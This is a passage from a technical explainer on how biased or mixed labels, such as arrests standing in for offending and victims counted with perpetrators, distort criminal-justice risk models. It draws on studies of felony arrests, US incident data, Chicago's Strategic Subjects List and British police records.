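ε/2 + a term proportional to (1/κ)√(1/n)

The term on the right shrinks as n grows, though slowly if the signal is weak, but ε/2 does not shrink. With s = 0.50 and f = 0.02, a person with a true risk of 60% has a score of 31%. The correct answer is yes, but the answer based on the label is no, so the signal strength is zero and more records of such people only reinforce the model's wrong answer.

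Zhu and colleagues also prove that the simplest method, training as if the labels were correct, comes close to this limit. A more sophisticated algorithm therefore cannot do much better in the worst case with only the same noisy labels. An analyst who also has good estimates of s and f may do better, because they can invert the formula to recover p(x).

Adding records from a disadvantaged group is a common remedy for unfair models, but it may not help if those records are mislabelled. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compared models trained with and without such a group, after changing 20% of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in true positive rates in six of eight comparisons. Only one of those six differences was larger than its standard deviation, so the experiment is weak evidence for excluding a group. It suggests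 that a developer should check a group's labels before collecting more of its records.

### When more inputs make predictions worse

Many developers give a model every input they have, reasoning that a useful input will improve the predictions and that the model will ignore a useless one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call this the "kitchen sink" approach and show that it can fail when the label is a proxy.

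They start with a simple model of arrests in two periods, 0 and 1. Z is the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, B is the person's criminal behaviour and A is the person's arrests. Each is a continuous quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, so a value says how far a person is from the average. The equations are:

B₀ = βZ + noise  
B₁ = βZ + noise  
A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise  
A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise

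The parameter α is the direct effect of neighbourhood on arrest, β is its effect on behaviour, and γ is the effect of behaviour on arrest. A fourth, δ, is the covariance between the noise terms for behaviour in the two periods, so people who offended more than expected in the past tend to do so again. The target is future behaviour, B₁, and the proxy is future arrests, A₁. One version of the risk model predicts A₁ from past arrests alone, and the kitchen-sink version adds neighbourhood.

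In simulations with α, γ and δ all set to 0.4, the kitchen-sink version predicted future arrests better at every value of β, but it predicted future behaviour worse when β was small.

The same arrest record suggests different amounts of offending in different places. Suppose two people each have three past arrests. If police make an arrest for one offence in five where the first person lives, three arrests suggest about 15 offences. If they make an arrest for one in ten where the second person lives, three arrests suggest about 30. The first person, who lives in the more heavily policed neighbourhood, has probably offended less. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person will probably also offend less in future, but is still more likely to be rearrested. A model trained on arrests therefore raises the first person's score when it should lower it.

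Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this. Let X be the inputs that both models use and Z the extra inputs. Write M₁ = E[Y′ | X] for the simple model and M₂ = E[Y′ | X, Z] for the kitchen-sink model. Then the difference between their mean squared errors on the true outcome is

E[(M₂ − Y)²] − E[(M₁ − Y)²] = (E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]) − 2E[Cov(M₂, Y | X)]

The bracket on the right, which is never negative, measures how much Z improves the prediction of the proxy. The last term measures whether, among people with the same X, the kitchen-sink model gives higher scores to those with higher values of the true outcome. If it gives them lower scores, or if there is no relationship, the right-hand side is positive and the extra inputs make predictions of Y worse. For a given covariance with Y, an input that predicts the proxy better adds more error to the predictions of Y.

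Corollary 1 covers a single extra input, Z, that enters the model linearly. Leaving Z out improves predictions of Y if, given X, Z has no average covariance with Y, or if its covariances with Y and Y′ have opposite signs. This condition is sufficient, and the equation in Theorem 1 implies a wider one. If Z is positively correlated with the proxy, given X, adding Z increases the squared error whenever its covariance with Y is less than half its covariance with Y′. An input can therefore make the predictions worse even when it is positively related to the true outcome.

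In the arrest model, if neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour (β = 0), the covariance between neighbourhood and future arrests, given past arrests, is 0.31 according to the equations in the paper's supplement. The covariance with future behaviour is −αγδ, or −0.064. The signs remain opposite until β reaches about 0.09. Even after that, the simple model has the lower squared error until β reaches about 0.38, when neighbourhood affects behaviour almost as strongly as it directly affects arrest.

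The conventional advice to include more inputs still holds for some kinds of label error. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the proxy equals the true outcome plus noise that is independent of all the inputs, adding inputs does not hurt and generally helps. A yes/no label usually cannot meet that condition, because its errors depend on risk. But the advice also holds if s and f are constant and s exceeds f. The formula for p′(x) then implies that any input that improves the prediction of true risk also reduces the squared error of a model trained on the proxy. The case for leaving inputs out therefore depends on the rates of detection or false labels varying with those inputs.

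### Evidence from felony arrests and health records

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the argument to 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model used age and the number of previous arrests. The kitchen-sink model added whether the current arrest took place in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests. Both models learned from real rearrests. Real offending was unknown, so the researchers simulated it, giving each person a probability of

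logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + ½ × previous arrests + ρZ)

Here Z is 1 for a high-policing area and 0 otherwise, and logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability. The value of ρ is unknown. A 30-year-old with two previous arrests has a 43% chance of offending if the current arrest was outside a high-policing area. If it was inside one, the chance is 21% when ρ is −1 and 67% when ρ is +1.

The simple model had the higher AUC against simulated offending when ρ was negative, and the kitchen-sink model had the higher AUC when ρ was sufficiently positive. A developer cannot learn from this result which value of ρ is correct. A negative ρ is plausible if police concentrate on certain districts for reasons unrelated to crime. If they go where crime is highest, and people arrested there really are more likely to reoffend, ρ could be positive. Arrest counts are not enough to determine which is true, because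 a district can have many arrests because of more crime, more police or both.

The health study had a better measure of the target. It used synthetic records, released by Obermeyer and colleagues, that imitate those of real patients. Both models predicted future medical costs. The kitchen-sink model used 150 predictors, including demographics, current health and past spending, while the simple model used only the 128 measures of current health. The researchers ranked patients by score and counted how many of those who would enter a care programme had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size they tried, up to about 20,000 places, the simple model selected more high-need patients and more Black patients.

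This is stronger evidence than the felony study because nobody had to simulate the patients' needs. But a chronic disease appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may be sicker than the test suggests. The simple model also left out spending, race, sex and age together, so it is impossible to tell which omission helped.

The admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues avoids the measurement problem because the researchers created the label bias themselves. They compared a model that used only 396 features drawn from the admissions staff's criteria with one that also used the text embeddings. The larger model predicted the biased scores better and the original scores worse. Their explanation relies on the covariance term in Theorem 1. If admissions officers base their scores almost entirely on those criteria, the larger model's predictions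 have no correlation with the original score once the criteria are known. That assumption is reasonable for this programme, where the researchers worked closely with the staff, but it would need separate evidence elsewhere.

### Defending the assumption about an input

To apply the theorem, a developer needs to know how an input correlates with both the proxy and the target, given the other inputs. The developer can compute only the correlation with the proxy from the training data, but the correlation with the target determines whether the input helps. A developer who includes neighbourhood because it raises the AUC against rearrest is assuming that its correlation with the target is large enough. Removing neighbourhood on principle also requires an assumption, and could discard real information about risk.

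Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest obtaining the true label for a subset of cases. Even a sample too small to train a model may be large enough to show whether adding an input improves predictions of the target. Where there are no true labels, they recommend simulating the target under a range of plausible assumptions, as they did with ρ, and using knowledge of the field to judge which are credible. They advise particular caution with inputs that have no obvious direct bearing on risk. To decide whether to include neighbourhood, for example, a developer would need evidence on whether people from heavily policed districts go on to offend at a different rate from people elsewhere with the same age and arrest record.

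## Estimating how far arrests depart from offending

To tell whether people in one district or group offend more often or police just catch them more often, an analyst needs a count of offences that doesn't come from arrests. Dividing arrests by that count gives a detection rate. Researchers have four main ways to get the count, and each leaves out some crimes.

### Where the count of offences comes from

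Victim surveys include unreported crimes, though not murder or drug offences. They ask victims what the offender looked like and whether police made an arrest. But victims can only describe offenders they saw, which excludes many burglaries and car thefts, and they may never hear about a later arrest.

Incident reports are police records of known crimes, whether or not an arrest followed, and often include a description of the offender from the victim or a witness. They cover millions of cases, including murders. But they include only crimes that police learn of, so an analyst must multiply the arrest rate in these files by the reporting rate to estimate the arrest rate for all offences. Some agencies may also leave out incidents that end without an arrest, which makes those agencies look more effective than they are.

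Self-report surveys ask people about their own offences and arrests. They are the main source of data on drug use and drunk driving, where there is usually no victim to ask. Some respondents lie or forget, and the surveys miss people in prison and many homeless people.

Direct observation doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. Researchers can measure drivers' speeds or watch an open-air drug market, then compare the people they see offending with the people police ticket or arrest. This works only for conduct in public. Researchers can also accompany officers on patrol, but they mostly see people the officers have chosen to approach, so they learn little about bias in that choice.

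All four methods estimate the detection rate s, but none estimates the false-label rate f, because a wrongful arrest appears in an incident report as a solved crime.

### Violent offences in 16 US states

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* uses 2007 to 2016 incident reports from 16 states that submitted all their crime data to the FBI's incident-based reporting system in 2014. The researchers kept incidents with one victim and one offender, both listed by police as Black or white. That left about 3.5 million incidents, more than three quarters of them simple assaults, which involve no weapon or serious injury.

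| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

Police arrested white offenders at a higher rate for every offence, which is the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Much of the gap comes from where the offences happened. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area. Within each city, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5% of those by white offenders. If police in the rest of the state made arrests at Nashville's rate, that concentration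 alone would produce a gap of about 13 percentage points, compared with the actual statewide gap of 20 points.

The effect on a risk tool depends on the area it covers. A tool trained and used only in Memphis would learn from labels that miss most assaults, but at similar rates for Black and white people. A statewide tool would understate risk in Memphis relative to Nashville, and would therefore tend to understate Black people's risk relative to white people's.

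Some difference remained within individual police agencies, where arrest rates were usually higher for white offenders. In a regression that adjusted for the victim, the circumstances and the agency, a white offender's estimated odds of arrest were 27% higher for robbery and 3 to 4% higher for assault, with no statistically significant difference for murder or rape.

They then checked whether those estimates were stable by refitting the regression on groups of incidents that differed in one characteristic at a time. A correctly specified model should produce roughly the same estimate for each group, but the estimates varied. When the victim was white, white offenders were typically more likely to be arrested than Black offenders. When the victim was Black, the association was weaker, and for rape and simple assault it reversed. In agencies where most offenders were of one race, the association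 for assault was weak or negative. The size and direction of the racial difference depend on which crimes an analyst includes, so the regression can't support a single correction for race.

An earlier study by Lantz and Wenger, which the paper discusses, shows the same sensitivity. Incidents with Black offenders led to fewer arrests overall, but when Black and white people offended together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested than the white offenders. The second comparison has the advantage that both people took part in the same crime, though mixed groups may not be typical.

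The paper offers two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data lack the detail on cooperation needed to separate the two. They also count most Hispanic people as white and can't show whether victims report Black and white offenders at different rates.

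### Is an arrest for violence an adequate proxy?

Developers who accept that drug arrests are a poor measure of offending often use arrests for violence instead. Beck and Blumstein concluded that these could be an almost racially unbiased measure. The argument is that the racial make-up of violent offenders in victim surveys roughly matches that of the people police arrest, that incident data show no general excess of arrests among Black offenders, and that officers have less discretion over violent crimes than over minor ones.

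Other research is broadly consistent with this. Sampson and Lauritsen, in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Crime and Criminal Justice*, found little evidence that racial disparities result from systematic, overt bias, although they thought the "drug war" of the 1980s and 1990s had made disparities worse. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) reports racial differences in serious offending and victimization as well as in arrests, and connects them to structural racism. The Sentencing Project, an advocacy group critical of the justice system, also accepts in *One in Five* that disadvantage contributes to higher rates of some violent and property crimes in certain communities of colour, though generally not of drug offences.

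The incident data show no sign that police, on average, arrest too many Black people for violence relative to the number who commit it. But "almost unbiased" is an overstatement for robbery, where the arrest rate for white offenders was nearly twice that for Black offenders. A label based on arrests for violence could make Black people look safer than white people with the same true risk. It would also undercount violence in places where police solve few crimes against Black victims.

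The differences between offences are a bigger problem than the differences between races. Suppose one man has a 20% chance of committing a rape and another has a 20% chance of committing an aggravated assault. Arrest rates for the two offences averaged 29% and 63% across the states, so a model trained on violent arrests would put the men's risks at 5.8% and 12.6%, even if victims reported every offence. Because many rapes go unreported, the model would understate the first man's risk even more. Violent arrest is a reasonable choice if a developer's main worry is that drug enforcement will inflate Black people's scores, but it is a poor way to compare people who are likely to commit different kinds of violence.

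When a label counts arrests for every crime, opposite errors for different crimes can cancel out. Suppose that in each of two racial groups 10% of people commit an assault and another 20% commit a drug offence. Police arrest 57% of the white assailants and 43% of the Black ones, as in the incident data, and 4% of the white drug offenders and 10% of the Black ones, which are invented figures. The share of people arrested is then 6.5% in the white group and 6.3% in the Black group, so the label looks fair although it is biased for both crimes. If another 40% of each group commit a drug offence instead of 20%, the shares become 7.3% and 8.3%. An auditor who looks only at the total could conclude that the label favours either group, or neither, depending on the mix of offences.

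### Adding the missing offences to arrest records

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* estimates how much unequal detection affects tools in use. The researchers drew 10,000 people from Harris County, Texas, court records from 1992 to 2012. They scored each person on four tools: the PSA's scales for new arrests and new violent arrests, Virginia's pretrial tool (VPRAI) and the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS3). They then compared Black and white people of the same sex and age band who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The score differences were small, but the comparison assumed that people with equal arrests had committed equal numbers of offences.

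To drop that assumption, the researchers estimated arrest rates by age, sex and race. They used a national drug survey for drug offences and drunk driving, and the national victim survey for other crimes. For each group and type of offence, with A arrests and an arrest rate of r, they calculated:

total offences: N = A / r  
offences without an arrest: U = λN − A

Here λ is the share of offences that the researchers assigned to people with an arrest record. If two groups each have 100 arrests, with arrest rates of 10% and 25%, and λ is 1, the groups have 900 and 300 hidden offences. The researchers distributed these hidden offences within each group by a random draw that gave more to people with more arrests. A second parameter, ω, set how strongly past arrests affected the draw. The researchers then repeated the comparison, matching people on total offences instead of arrests.

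| Tool | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 points | 7.1 points |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 |

A point is 1% of the tool's score range, so the gap of 7.1 points is a little over a third of a step on the PSA's six-point scale. It would change the category of some people but not most.

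The gap grows because the same arrest record implies different numbers of offences. *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) estimated that police arrest Black men over 30 for drug and drunk-driving offences about 2.5 times as often as white men of that age. If 25% of Black men's offences and 10% of white men's led to arrest, 12 offences would produce about three arrests for a Black man but about one for a white man, who would therefore get a lower score.

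The direction of this result follows almost automatically from the arrest rates. The simulation adds an estimate of the size, which depends on assumptions that nobody can check with the available data. The figures in the table use λ = 1, which implausibly assigns every hidden offence to somebody with an arrest record and none to people whom police never caught. However, the gaps between Black and white people were fairly stable when the researchers tried other values of λ and ω. Estimating λ from data made the gaps slightly smaller. Multiplying the arrest rates for Black people by five roughly doubled the gaps.

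The results for Hispanic people were much less stable, partly because the victim survey had too few cases to estimate separate arrest rates for them. National rates may also be wrong for Harris County. The larger gap on the violent-arrest scale does not necessarily contradict the incident data, because the matching also included drug and driving offences.

The results also concern past offences, and two people who committed the same offences may differ in future risk. The 2022 work by Zilka and colleagues instead compared people with the same score. At low scores, Black people had fewer estimated offences than white people. At high scores, the result was mixed and depended strongly on ω. This is a serious gap, because courts are most likely to detain people with high scores.

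### Does biased arrest data make fairness free?

If arrests are a bad measure of offending, a model that is worse at predicting arrests might be no worse at predicting offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used this argument against *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), which found that satisfying common definitions of fairness in Broward County, Florida, would mean releasing more high-risk defendants. The argument is sound in principle, but their accuracy figures do not test it because none measures offending.

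They trained models on COMPAS data and then imposed demographic parity, which requires a model to label equal shares of each group low risk. Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 52.5% for Black people and from 81.9% to 78.2% for everyone else. According to the article's appendix, the outcome the models predicted was COMPAS's own score, split into high and low. So these figures appear to measure how often the models agreed with COMPAS, not how often they correctly predicted even rearrest.

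A second test did use rearrest within two years. The article defines a "positive" prediction as high risk in one place and low risk in another, but the counts make sense only if it means low risk. The following results assume that meaning.

| | Standard model | Model with demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Black people labelled low risk | 403 of 621 | 607 of 621 |
| Others labelled low risk | 541 of 623 | 614 of 623 |
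| Rearrested Black people labelled low risk | 107 of 262 | 250 of 262 |
| Rearrested others labelled low risk | 124 of 179 | 171 of 179 |
| Accuracy against rearrest, Black people | 72.6% | 59.4% |
| Accuracy against rearrest, others | 75.8% | 72.4% |

The constrained model treats the groups equally by labelling 98% of people low risk. Its rearrest predictions are correct for 65.9% of people, compared with 64.5% if everyone were labelled low risk.

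This loss of accuracy could be an artifact of label bias only if many of the 143 additional rearrested Black people whom the model labels low risk had not offended. Evidence that police miss more white offenders would not establish that. It would mean that white people's scores are too low, as the 2017 paper points out, and not that Black people's scores are too high. If there were no false arrests, everyone who was rearrested would have offended, and the constrained model's accuracy in predicting offending among Black people would be at least about 13 points lower than the standard model's.

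Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have a better case if the target is violent crime, which they say is what judges and parole boards should care about. An arrest for drug possession is then a false label, and some of the 143 people may have been arrested only for offenses like that. Checking the models against violent rearrests would have been a useful, though imperfect, test of this.

Their results are also more favourable under a different constraint, equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. Even measured against rearrest, a flawed label, overall accuracy fell only from 76.5% to 75.9%. The model wrongly labelled 27 Black people high risk, down from 96, but it labelled 133 Black people low risk who were later rearrested, up from 62.

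The article also estimates that COMPAS scores are 12 to 19% higher for Black people than for otherwise similar people, and treats this as a strong indication of bias in arrest data. It says the comparison controls for criminal history, but its appendix lists no variable that measures criminal history. The estimate therefore can't separate biased arrests from differences in criminal record, let alone from differences in offending. Its claim that no evidence shows higher offending among Black people also conflicts with the National Academies' account of serious crime.

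### The evidence by type of crime

*Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024) reviews a large literature on racial differences in how well arrests measure crime, but finds that few researchers have tried to measure how much bias those differences produce in algorithms. The quality of the evidence also varies by type of crime.

| Type of crime | Racial difference in detection | Strength of the evidence |
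|---|---|---|
| Drug use and possession | Higher detection of Black people | Strong on direction, since differences in drug use do not explain the arrests. Weak on the size in any one place |
| Drunk driving | Higher detection of Black men | Moderate, and dependent on self-reports |
| Robbery and assault | Higher detection of white offenders overall, largely because of place | Strong for reported incidents in the 16 states. Weak for unreported ones |
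| Murder | Small | Moderate, because the data leave out cases with no known offender |
| Rape | Small among reported cases | Weak, because many victims do not report |
| Burglary and other theft | Unclear | Weak, because victims often do not see the offender |

Estimates of detection rates also go out of date. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* reports that the US drug arrest rate in 2024 was roughly half its 2019 level. Unless drug offending also halved, police now detect a smaller share of it. In that case, a developer who corrects current labels with the Harris County estimates, which end in 2012, would assume far too many arrests per offence. The racial ratio may also have changed, and checking this would require a new comparison of arrests with self-reports, preferably from the area where the tool is used.

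## Checking whether the label mixes victims with perpetrators

A label can correctly record that a shooting or an assault took place but be wrong about whether a person was the victim or the perpetrator. Better detection does not fix this, because police can know about every incident and still treat victims as offenders. This error happens in three ways, which need different remedies.

| Fault | What goes wrong | How to find it | Remedy |
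|---|---|---|---|
| A label that is positive for either role | Victims and offenders both count as 1 | Read the definition of the outcome | Use a separate label for each role |
| A victim label used to pick suspects | The label is accurate, but police read a high score as a sign of guilt | Compare the label with what the people who receive the scores do with them | Restrict the scores to protecting people |
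| A record that names the victim as the offender | An officer writes down the wrong person | Have independent reviewers re-examine a sample of cases | Correct the labels, or estimate the error rate |

Moderation classifiers that flag the targets of abuse along with the abusers have a similar problem, but most of the documented cases come from policing.

### One score for two different risks

Suppose one man has a 10% chance of being shot in the next year and a 1% chance of shooting somebody, and for another man these chances are reversed. A model predicts "involvement in a shooting", a label that is positive if either event happens. If the two events are independent, the chance that neither happens is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891 for each man, so both score 10.9%.

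The assumption of independence hardly matters here. The chance of either event is

P(shot or shoots) = P(shot) + P(shoots) − P(both)

which can only be between 10% and 11% for these men. Whatever the overlap, they get the same score if the overlap is the same for both.

The two men need different responses. The one who is likely to be shot might need a warning or help to move away, and a police visit that treats him as a suspect does nothing for his safety. Moving the man who might shoot someone to a new address does not protect his potential victims. A calibration test would not reveal the problem, because about 10.9% of people with this score would be involved in a shooting, as either victim or shooter.

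Combined labels also capture victims more completely than perpetrators, because police learn of most shooting victims but identify few shooters. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that in the early 2010s, Chicago police made arrests in fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings and under half of homicides. If police recorded every victim but arrested only one shooter in ten, the man likely to be shot would score 10.1%, and the man likely to shoot somebody would score 2.0%. Police who used this score to look for future shooters would mostly find future victims.

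A developer can check whether a label mixes victims with perpetrators by counting how many positive labels come from victims, how many from arrested people and how many from people who were both. The developer can also test the finished score against each role separately. If 60 of the 500 highest-scoring people are later shot and 10 are arrested for a shooting, the score mainly identifies victims.

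### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began using a series of models, built by the Illinois Institute of Technology with federal funding, to identify people at risk of gun violence. Version 1.0 of the resulting Strategic Subjects List reached district commanders in March 2013. It predicted who would be the victim of a homicide, so its label was unambiguous.

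The model had two inputs, both based on co-arrests, which are arrests of two or more people together. The first counted people who had been arrested with the subject and later became homicide victims. The second counted links one step further away, through somebody who had been arrested with the subject and also with a later victim. The model used links from the past five years and gave recent ones more weight, and the estimated risk rose faster as links added up. Neither input measured whether the subject had ever been violent.

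The department nevertheless called the 426 people on the list "persons of interest" and left commanders to decide what to do about them. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the programme for the RAND Corporation and interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts. Seven districts assigned officers to contact listed people, usually at their homes. Ten told officers to contact any listed people they noticed, especially those acting suspiciously, and five did some of both. At some meetings, senior officers advised commanders to look for ways to detain listed people for longer. Only one district had a formal programme that fitted the label. Its commander and someone from a non-profit visited people to warn them that they were at risk of being killed.

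Saunders and colleagues estimated the list's effect by comparing the people on it with similar people who were not. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one co-arrest link to a homicide victim, then weighted them to resemble the listed group in age, arrest history, past contact with police and risk score. The weighted comparison group had an effective sample size of about 273. The results cover the following year.

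| Outcome | Estimate for listed people relative to matched people | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| Arrested for a murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |

Being on the list did not make people measurably safer. Homicides in the city were falling, but the decline began before the list existed. The one significant difference was that listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

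That estimate is based on nine arrests in the listed group and five in the matched group. It comes from a regression with further adjustments, so it does not equal nine divided by five. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 6.7. The study also tested five outcomes, and the result would probably not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The increase in arrests is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

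The police told the researchers that when a shooting happened, they looked at people on the list as possible suspects, which could explain the extra arrests. This fits the finding that listed people had more recorded contact with officers, but that the extra contact did not account for the extra arrests. If the explanation is right, the department used a prediction of who would be killed to decide whom to investigate for shootings.

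Saunders and colleagues conclude that the programme did not reduce gun violence but "may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators". This is possible if the arrests were correct, but the researchers measured arrests rather than convictions. Arrests of listed people could also have risen because those people committed more shootings, or because police arrested them for shootings by other people. The researchers doubt that the list caused more shootings, though they cannot rule it out. They had the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests. Arrests prompted by a list can also distort the labels of any later model, because the prediction helped produce the outcome.

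The model's accuracy gave little reason to treat the 426 people as suspects. Three of them (0.7%) were killed within a year, compared with 0.4% of the 17,754 people with a co-arrest link. The list was therefore somewhat informative about who would be killed, but it left out 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims that year.

### From homicide victim to "party to violence"

Commanders had trouble using version 1.0 of the Chicago Police Department's risk model because it did not separate likely victims from people who were violent themselves. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), later versions predicted whether somebody would become a "party to violence" (the victim or the offender in a shooting) within 18 months, so the label itself mixed the two groups. The developers did start listing specific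 risk factors next to people's names to help police choose a response, but this would have helped only if officers understood them.

The models scored everybody whom police had arrested at least once in the previous four years, which was 399,412 people in July 2018. Crime victims with no arrests got no score, because the department gave unique identification numbers to people it had arrested and fingerprinted but not to victims. Somebody arrested for speeding could therefore have a score while a gunshot victim with no arrests did not. This is a serious omission for a tool meant partly to protect victims. It also made the scores look like a ranking of offenders, since everybody on the list had an arrest record.

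The Chicago Office of Inspector General examined versions 5 and 6. Their inputs included how often a person had been shot, how often they had been the victim of an aggravated assault or battery, and their arrests for violence and weapons. Past victimisation is a sensible input for a model that predicts who will be shot. But the department used the same total for very different purposes:

| Programme | What it did | How it used the score |
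|---|---|---|
| Custom Notification Program | Connected people at risk with social services, but could also lead to harsher charges after a later arrest | One of several factors in referrals |
| Targeted Repeat-Offender Apprehension and Prosecution Program | Worked with prosecutors to detain, convict and imprison repeat offenders | One of ten possible criteria |
| Gang Violence Reduction Strategy | Gathered intelligence and ran operations against gang members and their associates | One of four technical components |
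| Sheriff's Anti-Violence Effort | Offered voluntary conflict resolution and anger management to people in custody | The county sheriff's office used scores that police had shared |

A man could therefore have become a candidate for tougher prosecution partly because somebody had shot him. The advisory does not document such a case, but nothing in the score would have prevented one. From March 2015, officers also mentioned scores in arrest reports, which other agencies could read without an explanation of what the scores measured.

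Some officers misunderstood the scores. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought that all of them were gang members. In the department's data, 16.3% were confirmed gang members. The department shut down the models on 1 November 2019. The Chicago Office of Inspector General later recommended that any future programme consider whether a score indicates a risk of becoming a victim, an offender or both.

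A combined label also makes accuracy figures hard to interpret. The developers of the list reported that 29% of the 400 highest-scoring people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.7% homicide rate in version 1.0, because it covers a much broader outcome and a longer follow-up. It also does not show how many of the 400 were shot and how many were arrested, which a commander would need to know before choosing a response.

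### Victims in British police records

London's Metropolitan Police kept intelligence on alleged gang members in a database called the Gangs Matrix. In 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found that the database had a valid purpose but that police were using it unlawfully. The ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* explains that the database did not properly distinguish victims of crime from offenders, and that police shared it more widely than they needed to. The regulator said this could distress a disproportionate number of young Black men. Police removed hundreds of young people from the database and eventually discontinued it.

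The Gangs Matrix was a database, not a predictive model, but it shows how a bad label can arise before any training. A developer who used inclusion in the database as a label for gang offending would have trained a model to flag some victims of gangs.

A more recent British project caused alarm for a similar reason, although its label turned out not to mix victims with perpetrators. In April 2025 the Guardian reported that the UK was creating a tool to identify the people most likely to kill. The story drew on documents that Statewatch, a civil liberties group, had obtained through freedom of information requests about the Ministry of Justice's Homicide Prediction Project. According to Statewatch, Greater Manchester Police shared data on 100,000 to 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects.

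The Ministry of Justice's *Target variable definition* shows that the label counted only offenders, so it did not train the model to treat crime victims as potential murderers. The label's weakness was that the 58 offences it called "homicide" included wounding, arson endangering life and possessing a firearm with intent to endanger life. Many of these can happen without anybody dying. A reader who took the label literally would think the model predicted killings, when it mostly predicted violence that could have killed somebody.

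The ministry later used a new name, "serious violence", for the same kind of outcome in *Risk of serious violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, published on 16 December 2025. Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) studied 274,811 people who had at least one conviction and a full risk assessment before 2015. The label was a new conviction for serious violence between then and the start of 2024, and 4.2% of the people studied received one.

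The data used in these models covered far fewer people than the data-sharing agreement mentioned. Records from Greater Manchester and West Midlands Police were available for 8.4% to 8.7% of the people studied, or roughly 23,000 to 24,000. The Ministry of Justice (2023) had said in reply to a freedom of information request that it acquired police data only for people who met the study's criteria. Some of those people would also appear in police files as victims or witnesses, which may explain part of the difference between the two accounts. The published results show who was in the final dataset, but not what Greater Manchester Police originally sent.

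Even when the label covers only offenders, the inputs may mix victims with perpetrators. Setchi and colleagues list the 20 most important local police variables in a model that used only police data. One counts crimes in which the person was a suspect, but the top variable is whether the person had "been involved in an incident" outside their probation area, and the description does not give the person's role. If it includes incidents in which the person was the victim, having been attacked could raise their predicted risk of attacking somebody else.

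Such a variable might still predict violence accurately, but a probation officer who saw the score would want to know that it partly reflected victimisation. The Ministry of Justice's *Full Risk Assessment* form asks whether a project will clearly distinguish suspects, convicted people, victims and witnesses. An auditor should ask this about each variable, not just the dataset as a whole, and look out for the word "involved", which can cover both victims and perpetrators.

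The ministry describes the project as research, not an operational tool. Adding local police data did not significantly improve its predictions, though few people had such data, which limits what that result can show. The report recommends more research and encourages police forces to develop their own predictors of serious violence for people with convictions. Statewatch points out that the earlier documents referred to the system's "future operationalisation", so the project may influence tools that affect people's lives even if nobody uses its models directly.

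### When the record names the victim as the aggressor

In domestic abuse cases, a label can be wrong even if its definition covers only offenders. Officers who arrive after a fight may find two injured people with conflicting accounts and have to decide quickly who was the aggressor. If they arrest only the victim, both people's labels are wrong, because the victim is recorded as an offender and the abuser is not. If they arrest both, only the victim's label is wrong.

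Suppose police attend 100 incidents, each involving one man and one woman, one of whom abused the other. The man was the abuser in 80 cases and the woman in 20. Police name the wrong person as the abuser in 10% of cases, whether the abuser was the man or the woman. These numbers are all invented.

| | Actual abusers | Recorded as abusers | Victims among those recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 74 | 2 (3%) |
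| Women | 20 | 26 | 8 (31%) |

Police record 90% of abusers (s = 0.90) and 10% of victims (f = 0.10) as abusers, and these rates are the same for men and women. Because most of the victims are women, nearly a third of the women recorded as abusers are victims, compared with 3% of the men. A model trained on these records would overstate the women's risk, since their true rate of 20% is recorded as 26%, and understate the men's, since their true rate of 80% is recorded as 74%.

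An earlier mistake can make a later one harder to detect. If police wrongly arrest a woman, a model may treat the arrest on her record as a sign of risk. If police also rely on that record at the next incident, they may be more likely to arrest her again, and the model would then appear to have predicted her behaviour correctly.

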